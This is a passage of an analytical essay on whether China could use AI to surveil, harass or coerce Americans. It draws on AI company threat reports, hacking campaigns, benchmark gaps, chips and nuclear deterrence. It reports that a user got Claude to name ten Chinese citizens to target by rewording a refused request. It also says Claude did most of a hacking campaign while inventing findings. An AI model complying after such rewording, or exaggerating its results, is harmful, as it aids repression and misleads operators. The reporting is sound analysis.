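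Much of the harassment takes place online. In 2023 American prosecutors charged 34 Chinese police officers with using fake social media accounts to harass dissidents in the United States and elsewhere. Some allegedly hacked into critics' livestreams. The officers are thought to be in China, so no court has tested the charges.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) gives the most detailed account of how Chinese police do this work. OpenAI had banned a ChatGPT account linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement, who used it to edit status reports on "cyber special operations". According to one report, the user's province had 300 operators, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere. The operators used thousands of fake accounts and more than 100 tactics, such as flooding critics' conversations with irrelevant posts, targeting their families and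 filing false complaints against their accounts. According to the user, operators once posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident, apparently living in the United States, that their public statements had broken the law. Others sent a social media company forged US county court documents to try to get material removed.

These teams used AI to monitor and profile people, translate, and write posts. Most of this AI seems to have been Chinese. The user mentioned experiments with DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, which the teams ran on their own computers. The user used ChatGPT mainly to edit the reports. ChatGPT refused to help plan a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, but about two weeks later the user returned with a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign.

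OpenAI found traces of some of these operations. The user described spreading a false report that the dissident Jie Lijian had died, and fake obituaries and photos of a gravestone had circulated in August 2023. The user also claimed that operators had provoked another critic, Hui Bo, into arguing on X and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. By November 2025, X had restricted his account and searches for his name turned up many impostors, but he was still posting. OpenAI could not confirm the story about the immigration officials, and people who write status reports for their superiors have reason to exaggerate.

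Chinese security offices have also used American AI to keep files on exiles. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published that September, describes several groups of accounts that the company banned:

- **Religious leaders.** An intelligence desk had Claude compile files on Catholic cardinals, Taiwanese Presbyterians, Tibetan exiles and Falun Gong members. The template asked for anything that the authorities could use as leverage.
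- **Dissidents abroad.** A local state security bureau had Claude write daily briefings on overseas activists, including Hong Kong democrats and Uyghur groups. The bureau also asked for the meeting point and route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver.
- **Uyghurs in Syria.** An operator who spoke no Arabic used Claude to recruit informants with access to Uyghur fighters. The operator singled out targets who still had family in Xinjiang.

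These cases mostly involve places outside the United States, so they illustrate how Chinese agencies treat exiles in general. Anthropic is confident that the work served the Chinese state but less sure who did it. For example, it has only low confidence that the operator in the Syrian case was a contractor and not a state security officer. The company cannot see what Chinese officials did with the files.

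OpenAI had disclosed similar plans earlier. In February 2025 it reported that a group had used its models to build a tool for monitoring social media posts in Western countries and sending reports to Chinese security services, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*. That October it described a request for help drafting a proposal for an "early warning" system to track the travel of Uyghurs whom the authorities consider high-risk. The proposal is evidence that officials wanted such a system, but it doesn't show that they built it.

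### Politicians and officials

In 2025 researchers at Vanderbilt University obtained internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company that works closely with the government. The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) reported that the company had run influence campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan and collected data on influential Americans. GoLaxy had profiles of at least 117 members of Congress (more than a fifth) and over 2,000 other political figures and thought leaders, according to an essay by the researchers in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025). The Record reported that all 117 were Republicans.

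GoLaxy collected millions of social media posts, used them to build psychological profiles, and had a Chinese language model write messages to suit each person. The researchers found these methods in active use only in Asia and the Pacific. They think GoLaxy was preparing to expand to the United States, though nobody has documented a GoLaxy campaign aimed at Americans.

GoLaxy denies the researchers' claims. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) noted that reporters could not verify the documents when the story broke. Vanderbilt has since released them as Goldstein and Benson's *The GoLaxy Documents*, so other people can examine them. Even if the documents are authentic, a company that sells influence campaigns may exaggerate what its software can do. Lobbyists and campaign consultants also keep files on members of Congress, but GoLaxy's files would become much more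 dangerous if someone combined them with private information.

Chinese hackers have obtained some private information of that kind. A group that American officials call Salt Typhoon broke into at least nine US telecommunications companies and reached the private communications of "a limited number of individuals", mostly people involved in government or politics (Fortune, 2024). No public evidence shows that China has used those communications to blackmail or pressure an American official. Victims of blackmail rarely report it, so the absence of known cases is only slightly reassuring.

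US agencies have consistently and confidently attributed the break-ins to China. The role of particular Chinese companies is less clear. In August 2026, a House investigation found that three state-owned Chinese telecom companies still had equipment, data center space or connections in the United States despite earlier crackdowns. One of their networks appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers, according to *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Internet traffic passes through many companies' networks without their help or knowledge, so the route alone does not prove that the company took part. Chinese experts quoted in the Party-owned Global Times article *US Congress ‘Salt Typhoon’ report politicizes cybersecurity, lacks technical evidence* (Chen, 2026) say that the investigation's claims have no factual basis.

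### The general public

Salt Typhoon also affected many people with no connection to politics. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the hackers took large numbers of records, which showed whom customers had contacted, when and where, but contained no audio or text. FBI officials later said the group had been active since 2019 and stolen data from millions of Americans, according to Digital Watch's *FBI says China’s Salt Typhoon breached millions of Americans’ data*.

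This is the broadest Chinese surveillance of Americans that investigators have documented. As with chatbot records, exiles have the most to fear from it. A Tibetan exile's call records could reveal which friend in Lhasa passes on news, and Chinese police can question that friend.

The hackers got in through the most basic weaknesses, according to Michael Machtinger, an FBI official. In February 2026 he called the threat "still very, very much ongoing", CyberScoop's *FBI* (2026) reports. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that the US government had received a warning four years earlier that security weaknesses in the phone networks had become "perilous". The hackers did not need AI or any other advanced technology to get in, and staying ahead of China in AI would not have fixed these weaknesses.

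Another Chinese group, Volt Typhoon, targets the computers of organizations that supply water, power, transport and communications. CISA (2024), the federal cybersecurity agency, concluded with the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA) that the hackers wanted to be able to disrupt these services during a major crisis or war. The Washington Times (2026) reported that investigators found them in computers in the continental United States and on Guam. Officials think one aim is to slow the American military if it has to mobilize. Such disruption would coerce the US government rather than control individuals, but people of no interest to Beijing would still lose electricity or water.

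Nobody has linked a major American outage to Volt Typhoon, and experts disagree about how much access the group still has. Kristina Walter, an NSA official, said in 2025 that it had not succeeded in staying inside critical infrastructure, according to HSToday's *Volt Typhoon Was ‘Not Successful’ at Persisting in Critical Infrastructure, NSA Says*. But The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities* reports that Robert Lee, who runs the security company Dragos, said in February 2026 that the hackers were still very active and that there were compromised sites "we will never find".

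Lee's company sells protection to utilities, and Walter was describing her own agency's work. Both could be partly right, because Lee accepts that several of the largest electricity companies can find and remove the hackers, while many small water utilities cannot. China denies any involvement. None of these officials or companies attributes the break-ins to AI.

Chinese operators have also tried to influence public opinion, with much less success. The group that posed as Americans to criticize data centers also asked ChatGPT for comments insulting Li Ying, a dissident known online as Teacher Li, but ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on him. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes another group that used ChatGPT to produce comments and cartoons criticizing American tariffs. That group told ChatGPT to draw President Trump but never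 Xi Jinping. OpenAI put the impact of this activity in the lowest of six categories because the posts stayed on one platform and most drew little or no response. OpenAI could not determine which Chinese institution the second group worked for.

OpenAI has a stake here because it needs data centers and both groups were attacking its industry. But it would have had little commercial reason to report that the posts failed, so that finding is fairly credible.

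### Hacking done mostly by AI

In the operations described so far, AI mostly helped people read and write. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign in which AI carried out most of the hacking itself. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude against roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed that the hackers broke into a handful of them.

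Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved important steps. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. If an operation takes 10 to 20 percent as much human work as before, the same staff can run five to ten times as many. The real gain was probably smaller, because Claude exaggerated and sometimes invented findings, so people had to check its results. Models have improved a great deal since then.

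Anthropic's report contains no technical traces that other investigators could use to check who was responsible, and China's foreign ministry said the company had no evidence. The attribution therefore relies more on one company's word than the attribution of Salt Typhoon, which several governments have investigated. The targets were also organizations, not individual Americans. But phone companies, hospitals and employers hold information about almost everyone, so making organizations easier to hack could expose the public too.

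In a 2026 case, Anthropic found a Chinese-speaking group, probably in Changsha, that used Claude to look for software flaws around the clock and targeted about 50 organizations. Thirteen automated agents collected material from websites, including public US military and government sites, but the group concentrated its hands-on break-ins on victims inside China. Two members were undergraduates, one of whom was applying for a hacking job at a security company. The group's interests matched those of Chinese intelligence, but it is unclear whether its members worked for the government.

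### Whether the operations needed a Chinese lead

| Operation | What AI contributed | Whose AI |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan police station | Nothing known | None |
| "Cyber special operations" | Monitoring, profiling, translation and posts; edited reports | Mostly Chinese; ChatGPT for the reports |
| Files on religious leaders and dissidents | Did the work of analysts | American |
| GoLaxy's profiles | Analyzed personalities and wrote tailored messages | Chinese |
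| Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon | Nothing known | None |
| Posts about data centers and tariffs | Wrote posts and drew cartoons | American |
| 2025 hacking campaign | Did most of the hacking | American |

None of these operations required China to be ahead in AI. Chinese users reached ChatGPT and Claude despite the companies' bans on access from China, often by disguising their location. According to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), all the surveillance operations that Anthropic reported that September used its less powerful models. Keeping advanced chips out of China would not have stopped any operation that ran on an American company's computers.

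The known cases probably overstate the role of American AI, because American companies detect a Chinese operation mainly when someone involved uses an American product. OpenAI can see what people do with ChatGPT, and Anthropic can see what they do with Claude, but neither can see a Chinese police officer using DeepSeek on a police computer. The status reports on cyber special operations suggest that this is what officers mostly do.

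A Chinese lead would free these offices from American companies' refusals and bans, but so far those have been minor obstacles. The campaign against Takaichi went ahead without ChatGPT. In another case, Claude refused to write a weekly report on suppressing unrest, but after the user reworded the request, it produced guidance that named ten Chinese citizens to target. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's work on such threats, told Axios that some users the company had blocked moved to open models. Chinese companies already make several models that are good enough for writing files and fake posts. A lead matters more for hacking well-defended networks, because the side with the better model may find flaws that the other side has missed.

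### How far cheaper labor could extend this reach

Sceptics can point to China's poor record of influencing the public. OpenAI found that one Chinese unit reported making more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of them received more than 300 shares or comments. The videos OpenAI found from the campaign against Takaichi had fewer than ten views each. Anthropic likewise found that most influence operations, whichever country ran them, reached few real people, except where state media already had an audience.

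Using language models to write posts may not help influence operations much, because the models cannot supply readers as easily as they supply text. In a Russian operation that OpenAI studied, a single request to ChatGPT produced seven posts, six of which appeared on X under different names. One post, from an account with over 600,000 followers, had more than 150,000 views, while another, from an account with 827 followers, had 57.

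OpenAI replies in *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* that anyone who measures China's operations by likes and retweets is "missing the point". The reply is convincing for harassment, because 50 fake accounts can threaten a student even if nobody else reads their messages. It is less convincing for attempts to change American opinion about tariffs, which can work only if Americans see them.

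Cheaper labor matters most in surveillance. Anthropic says the Chinese religious affairs unit once had many teams of analysts and is now a single office that uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. The company does not say how many people the unit employed before the change, so outsiders cannot calculate the saving. Klein told Axios that AI was making such surveillance cheaper and more efficient but not fundamentally changing whom governments target.

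An office that completed 3,000 investigations a month could investigate every member of an exile community of 10,000 in less than four months. China would need about 9,400 such offices to cover all 340 million Americans within a year. Cheaper surveillance will therefore probably spread first within exile communities, from well-known leaders to people who once went to a march. The desk already targeted private citizens as well as prominent clergy.

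More automation could eventually make it cheaper to watch the general public too, but coercion would remain harder. In China, police can act on more files by visiting more relatives. In the United States, AI might help operators impersonate officials. OpenAI banned a small group of accounts, probably Chinese, that had asked for information about Americans, the locations of federal buildings, and advice on face-swapping software, according to Insurance Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026). The users' intentions are unknown.

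The Party has much less leverage over an American with no family, property or business in China. The most likely exception is someone with a damaging secret. A model that searched stolen emails for affairs, debts and crimes could find people to blackmail. Phone companies and employers can reduce that danger by keeping less data and protecting it better, whichever country has the best AI.

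## Whether China is likely to lead, and how much power a lead would give

The Chinese Communist Party would need a lead in AI to rule Americans, and might need one to coerce the US government militarily. At the end of 2026, China does not have one. Its best models were about four to eight months behind the best American ones in the first half of the year, and they have fallen further behind on one widely used ranking since October.

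### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and estimates how long Chinese models take to match earlier American ones. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI has also compared open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, with closed ones, and found an average gap of four months in early 2026.

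The Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI, got a larger figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro. It found that the model performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. CAISI used nine tests of hacking, programming, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. DeepSeek's model scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. Every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 has about a 93 percent chance of solving a task that DeepSeek's model has a 50 percent chance of solving.

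On the tests DeepSeek chose, the same model was only about two months behind. It scored 90 percent on a public set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 96 for GPT-5.5. On a private programming test that CAISI had built, the scores were 44 and 78. Private tests are better evidence because developers can tune a model to public ones, and public questions may end up in its training data. CAISI also chose its tests before it saw any results, which makes it less likely that it picked tests to favor American companies.

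The company Artificial Analysis (2026) ranks models by a weighted average of their test scores. In July 2026 it put Moonshot's Kimi K3 third in the world, three points behind the leader. In late October it rebuilt its index so that 60 percent of the score comes from tests with private questions or answers. It reported that the best Chinese model at the time, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was three points behind the leader on the old version and 12 behind on the new one. The Chinese AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, put the gap at 18 points by early December.

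| Measurement | Best Chinese model | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Several | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Artificial Analysis, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 3 points (57 against 60) |
| Artificial Analysis, October 2026, new tests | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 12 points (46 against 58) |
| Same index, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 18 points (47 against 65) |

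Nine of those 18 points appeared because the tests changed. Six more came in the next few weeks, as American companies released stronger models and no Chinese company released one that beat Kimi. A good Chinese release could recover some of those six.

Newspapers often give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look smaller. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) put it at 2.7 percent in April. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cited Bloomberg Intelligence's figure for June. In October the Party-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a record low of around 3 percent, less than three weeks before Artificial Analysis published its new index. When both models do well on a test, a small difference in scores can hide a large difference in reliability. DeepSeek's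 model made two and a half times as many mistakes on the science questions, with a score of 90 percent against 96.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that a gap in months also depends on how it is measured. Companies release models at intervals, so a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an American one. If American models scored 50 in January and 60 in July, and a Chinese model scored 55 in October, the Chinese model would be nine months behind the weaker American model and three months behind the stronger one. A straight line between the two American scores reaches 55 in April, which would put the gap at six months.

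A model's hacking ability matters more to the safety of Americans' water supply than its average performance across skills. In a preliminary US government test, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company's network, while the best American models completed 28.5. But Kimi completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so a model that is clearly behind can still threaten a small, badly defended utility.

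### Chips

China has excellent AI researchers, as Anthropic acknowledges, but far fewer chips than the United States. Anthropic cites an analysis of production plans that projects that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Huawei's output could still grow during that time, since the percentage falls whenever Nvidia's output grows faster. The comparison leaves out China's smaller chipmakers and the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, which American laboratories use heavily.

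Huawei's manufacturers cannot buy the machines that print the finest circuits, and China makes too little of the fast memory that AI chips need. Another study that Anthropic cites estimates that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI industry if Washington tightened its controls.

China covers part of its chip shortage with smuggled chips and chips rented in Southeast Asian data centers. US officials believe DeepSeek trained its latest model on American chips it could not legally buy. These sources help China keep up, but they would be a weak basis for overtaking the United States, because Washington could cut off the rented chips by changing one law.

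Anthropic wants tighter controls, so its account needs checking, but Chinese developers also describe a shortage of advanced chips. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told an interviewer in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing that a Chinese company had at most a 20 percent chance of overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years.

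China has plenty of cheap electricity, which helps it run weaker chips in larger numbers. The American advantage also depends on Taiwan, where factories make most of Nvidia's best chips. A Chinese blockade of the island could narrow the compute gap more than years of investment in Huawei.

### Distillation

Chinese companies can also learn from American models by training on their answers. The most valuable answers are now records of a model working through a long task, rather than short replies to questions. Qi gives the example of a difficult programming task, in which a strong model reads a large body of code, finds the fault, plans a repair, runs tests and changes its approach when they fail. A record of these steps can teach a weaker model to work the same way, and producing it from scratch would take much more compute.

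In February 2026 Anthropic reported that people connected with DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. On September 8 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026).

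Sources disagree about how much distillation explains the narrowing gap. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026), Reuters quoted an unnamed US official as saying that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Outsiders cannot settle the question from the number of exchanges, because they do not know which ones the companies trained on or how much their models improved as a result. Chinese officials defend distillation as a standard technique, and American companies use it on their own models.

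If the US official is right about the importance of distillation, a Chinese lead is less likely than the narrow gap suggests. Copying a stronger model's work helps companies catch up more than it helps them overtake, and a company in front has no stronger model to copy. American companies are also making it harder to collect their models' reasoning. If distillation matters little, Chinese laboratories are stronger than US officials think, and blocking distillation will not hold them back much.

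### Better algorithms

The country with more chips would lead if using more of them were the main way to improve AI. Anthropic wrote in its May 2026 paper that most gains had historically come from more compute. But in December its chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the best in the world, took fewer than 100 septillion (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) calculations to train. Our World in Data estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took 940 septillion.

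Better algorithms can help China because a laboratory with few chips can still develop good ideas, as DeepSeek showed, and can learn from other people's. Customs checks cannot stop algorithms from entering the country.

Chips still matter for finding those algorithms, because researchers need them to test their ideas. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a simple model from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of progress is proportional to research labor to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. By that formula, a laboratory with equally good staff and one eleventh of the compute would progress about a third as fast on its own, though it could make up much of the difference by copying published ideas.

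Some ideas are also more useful to laboratories with more chips. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, imagines a technique that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and very large ones four times as efficient. A Chinese laboratory with fewer chips would gain less from copying it.

China is therefore unlikely to take the lead in frontier models in the next two years. To do so, it would probably need a discovery that American companies could not quickly copy, a war that cut off the supply of chips from Taiwan, or a long American pause that China did not join. Staying a few months behind is much easier, particularly if the loopholes remain open.

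### Whether Beijing is racing to AGI

China's leaders have put more emphasis on using AI than on being first to AGI. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI+" plan, which calls for usage of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Xi Jinping had told the Politburo that April that AI development should concentrate on applications. He also called for self-reliance in chips and basic software, which would help in a race to AGI too.

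Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. Liang has said that DeepSeek's goal is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced in September 2025 that his company was aiming for superintelligence. But most Chinese developers compete to supply cheap, capable models, an approach DW describes as "good enough" technology. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American companies with dozens of strong Chinese ones. Having many strong companies helps China spread AI through its economy, but it also divides scarce chips among them.

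The Chinese government's treatment of Nvidia is hard to reconcile with a short race to superintelligence. Leaders who believed that the first country to get there would rule the world would want every good chip they could get. Yet in 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to satisfy American rules. In January 2026 customs officers reportedly held up the much stronger H200 before Beijing let the big technology companies buy it. Officials seem to have weighed the companies' need for chips against the government's wish to give Huawei customers. That would make very little sense if they expected the race to be decided by 2028, but it fits a government preparing for a contest of ten years or more.

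Private investors also put far more into AI in the United States ($285.9 billion) than in China ($12.4 billion), according to Stanford figures that The Next Web reported. The Chinese figure leaves out state money, which is substantial. China's largest chip fund, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). But even if the fund spent all of that in one year, it would be about a sixth of the American private investment.

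Outsiders could have missed a secret project, though one large enough to overtake American companies would need so many chips and so much electricity that it would be difficult to hide. China's leaders could also change their policy if their beliefs about AI changed. An American breakthrough, for example, could persuade them that they had been wrong to wait.

### From a better model to a stronger army

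Anthropic's claim that a government can field a new capability "in weeks, not years" draws on the war in Ukraine, where engineers and soldiers have cut the time to design, test and change weapons to weeks. Ding answers in ChinAI that people have exaggerated AI's role in that war's drones. He has studied how more than ten technologies with many uses, such as electricity, spread through economies. Armies took decades to absorb electricity, and they gained more from better communication, transport and supply than from spectacular new weapons.

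He thinks China is slower at this than the United States partly because Chinese businesses use cloud services at half the American rate, even though China has huge cloud companies. In a forthcoming paper he finds that China is well behind in sharing technology, facilities and staff between civilian and military work.

Other evidence favors China. According to the Stanford report, China installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate, and its police bought facial recognition within months of local unrest. The Party seems to adopt technology quickly in the areas it cares about most, factories and policing. Low cloud use among small businesses is weak evidence about how fast the army would adopt a new targeting system.

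The speed of adoption can easily matter more than a few months' lead in development. If American developers are eight months ahead but the US military takes three years to adopt a capability, a Chinese military that takes two years will start using it four months before the US military does, and one that takes four years will start 20 months after.

Both sides are partly right, because "weeks" is a fair estimate for hacking but too short for most of what an army does. A hacking unit can start using a new model on the day it gets access, with no factories to build and few people to train. The group that used Claude against some 30 organizations in 2025 needed little more than accounts. A drone swarm, however, needs motors, batteries, radio links, crews and a plan for when the enemy jams the signals.

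AI that automates research could also speed up the slower step of putting inventions to use. Ding expects organizations to need time to reorganize around AI, but much better systems could write the software that connects a new weapon to old ones, train its users and run simulated battles. Factory production, live tests and generals' decisions would still take time. If inventions came ten times as fast but armies adopted them no faster than before, most would go unused.

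### Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

The Party could not rule Americans against their will unless China overcame the American nuclear arsenal. *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025), a Foreign Affairs essay by Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, argues that AI is unlikely to give any country that power. It notes that the American economy is almost 15 times as large as Russia's, yet Washington struggles to make Moscow do what it wants, largely because Russia has nuclear weapons. To overcome a nuclear arsenal, an attacker would have to destroy the weapons before anyone could fire them, prevent the order to fire, or shoot the missiles down.

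**Submarines.** The US Navy has 14 submarines that carry nuclear missiles and usually keeps eight or more at sea. AI could search recordings from underwater microphones, satellites and magnetic sensors for faint traces that people miss. But it can only find traces that reach a sensor, and a slow-moving submarine makes very little noise in a loud ocean. The attacker would also have to track each submarine continuously, because one that escapes could soon be hard to find again. At 5 knots, about twice walking speed, it could be anywhere within 220 kilometers after a day, an area about the size of the state of Georgia.

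An attacker with an independent 90 percent chance of sinking each of ten submarines would have only a 35 percent chance of sinking all ten. A single survivor could carry about 80 warheads. A new sensor that could detect submarines throughout the oceans would change this calculation by exposing all the boats at once. China would have to spread such sensors across the Atlantic and the Pacific, where the US Navy would have a good chance of noticing them.

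**Missiles in silos.** The locations of the 400 American land-based missiles are public, so China doesn't need AI to find them. Destroying them would take 800 warheads, assuming the common allowance of two per silo in case one fails. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that China had about 600 warheads in total in early 2025. China is building more, but that depends more on reactors, factories and time than on better AI models. The president would also have up to half an hour's warning in which to launch the missiles.

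**Missiles on trucks.** China and Russia rely on truck-mounted nuclear missiles, while the United States has none. AI would help an attacker find these trucks more than it would help at sea, because satellites already take more pictures than people can examine. But a truck driving at 40 kilometers an hour could be anywhere within 20 kilometers of its starting point after a missile's half-hour flight, unless the attacker can track it the whole way and redirect the missile. Tunnels and decoys make the search harder. Even so, an American lead in AI would endanger China's smaller arsenal sooner than an equally large Chinese lead would endanger the American one.

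**Launch orders.** Hacking the command system would be much quicker than hunting for weapons, and far better AI could produce the worst surprise here. But the United States has several separate ways to send an order, including aircraft that trail long antennas to reach submarines, and an attacker would have to block them all at once. A country can also prepare for losing contact with its forces. British prime ministers leave handwritten letters in each missile submarine that tell the commander what to do if the government no longer exists. Copying this would make the United States harder to disarm, but it would also make a mistaken launch more likely.

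**Missile defense.** An attacker could try to shoot down the few weapons that survived its attack. If a defense stopped 95 percent of the 80 warheads from one submarine, about four would still get through, and each could destroy the center of a large city.

Each of these obstacles could in principle be overcome, and Winter-Levy and Lalwani's conclusion is a judgment about technology that does not exist yet. But the attacker would need every part of the plan to work on the first attempt. Nuclear weapons protect Americans much less against smaller forms of coercion, because no president would start a nuclear war over a cyberattack on a power company.

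### When a lead of months becomes a lead of years

A lead is useful only if its holder can act on it before the other side catches up. With a six-month lead, China could find flaws in the software of American utilities and phone companies and break in before defenders with a similar model found them, which would give it leverage in a crisis. Building and placing thousands of undersea sensors would take longer than six months, even if AI designed them quickly.

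A lead of several years would be different. A country that far ahead in AI capable of doing research could build the factories as well as produce the designs, and today's estimates of what a sensor can detect would be a poor guide to what that country might achieve. Aschenbrenner's comparison with the Gulf War requires a lead this long, or progress so fast that as much happens in months as now happens in years.

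Such an acceleration may have begun. According to Qi, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic showed internal data to outside evaluators, estimated that the company's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Tadepalli reports that the evaluators attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI itself, but argues that AI's share is below half because the company's growing research compute explains much of it. Outsiders cannot easily judge these claims, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

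If only the leader accelerated like this, the lag in months would understate its lead. Suppose a follower starts eight months behind and keeps to the old pace while the leader moves 1.9 times as fast. A year later, the follower reaches a level that the leader passed about ten months earlier, so the lag has grown by only about two months. But at its own pace, the follower would need almost 19 months to reach the leader's current level.

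Qi expects something similar between the two countries. Chinese companies used to benefit from stronger American models because they could learn from the models' answers. Now American companies are closing off access to those answers while using the same models to build the next ones. He acknowledges that there isn't yet enough evidence of a lasting difference in speed. Chinese laboratories can also use AI in their research, including open models that improve every few months, and a follower does not have to repeat the leader's failed experiments. If the acceleration lasts, it will favor whoever is ahead when it takes hold, which at present would be a few American companies rather than the Party.

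## Whether the Party would want to control Americans

Even with a very large lead in AI, the Party would have to choose to use it to take away Americans' freedom. People who warn of Chinese control say little about whether it would. Most describe how the Party treats people in China and expect it to treat Americans the same way once it can.

Nathan Robinson, who edits the left-wing magazine Current Affairs, disputes that expectation in *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, his 2026 reply in the magazine to Amodei's essay. He writes that authoritarianism is "an internal characteristic of countries" and does not make a government a threat to anyone abroad. He thinks Americans should ask whether China is aggressive. By that test he considers the United States more dangerous, citing the Vietnam War, the wars after September 11 and President Trump's seizure of Venezuela's president.

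China's recent record is less violent than that of the United States. China last fought a major war in 1979, when it invaded Vietnam for about a month, and the United States has fought several since. But China was much weaker for most of that time and had fewer opportunities to go to war. American wars are also not evidence of what the Party plans, since both countries could be dangerous.

Repression at home and aggression abroad are harder to separate than Robinson suggests, because a government that fears its own people has reasons to quarrel with foreigners who might embarrass it or encourage opposition at home. Denny Roy of the East-West Center in Honolulu gives examples in Asia Times. Mao sent troops into the Korean War in 1950, perhaps mainly because he feared his new government would not survive the political pressure of having an American ally on its border. During the pandemic, Beijing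 punished Australia economically for requesting an investigation into where Covid came from.

### The security dilemma

Robinson also criticizes Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma, in which one state's defenses look like threats to another. Governments cannot be sure of each other's intentions, and most weapons used for defense can also be used to attack. A government that arms out of fear takes its rival's response as proof that it was right to be afraid. Both can end up less safe even if neither wanted a war.

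AI fits this pattern closely, because a model that finds flaws in American software for engineers to repair can also find flaws in Chinese software for hackers to exploit. Export controls fit it too, because Americans may think of them as protection while Chinese officials see them as an attempt to keep China weak and respond by spending more on chips and missiles.

Scholars disagree about whether governments can escape the security dilemma. The political scientist Charles Glaser argues in *Fear Factor* (Foreign Affairs, 2024) that restraint and cooperation can be a state's best options. His example is the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up most missile defenses. Each side could then rely on its ability to retaliate and had less need for more missiles. Rosato is more pessimistic. In *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* (2026), he examined great powers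 from 1871 to 1990 and concluded that they always face the dilemma and almost always respond by competing.

If Rosato is right, the cooperation Robinson recommends will be hard to achieve. But Rosato's theory also explains the rivalry without assuming that the Party wants to rule anyone in America, since fear on both sides would be enough to cause it.

### Two readings of Party documents

The fullest case that China has large ambitions is *The Long Game* (2021) by Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House. Doshi read decades of Party speeches, memoirs and policy documents and compared them with what China did. He concluded that the Party has a long-term strategy to "displace the United States as world leader". In his account, the Party began by quietly weakening American influence in Asia after the Cold War, started building its own there after the 2008 financial crisis,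 and has been extending it worldwide since about 2016.

Kang, Wong and Chan (2025), in *What Does China Want?*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion from similar sources. They used software to analyze 12,000 articles and hundreds of speeches by Xi Jinping. According to their introduction, reprinted in the newsletter Pekingnology, they chose the most authoritative sources: the Party's newspaper *People's Daily*, its policy magazine *Qiushi*, and speeches by senior leaders. They tracked three phrases: "struggle", "rise of the East, decline of the West", and "no intention to replace the United States".

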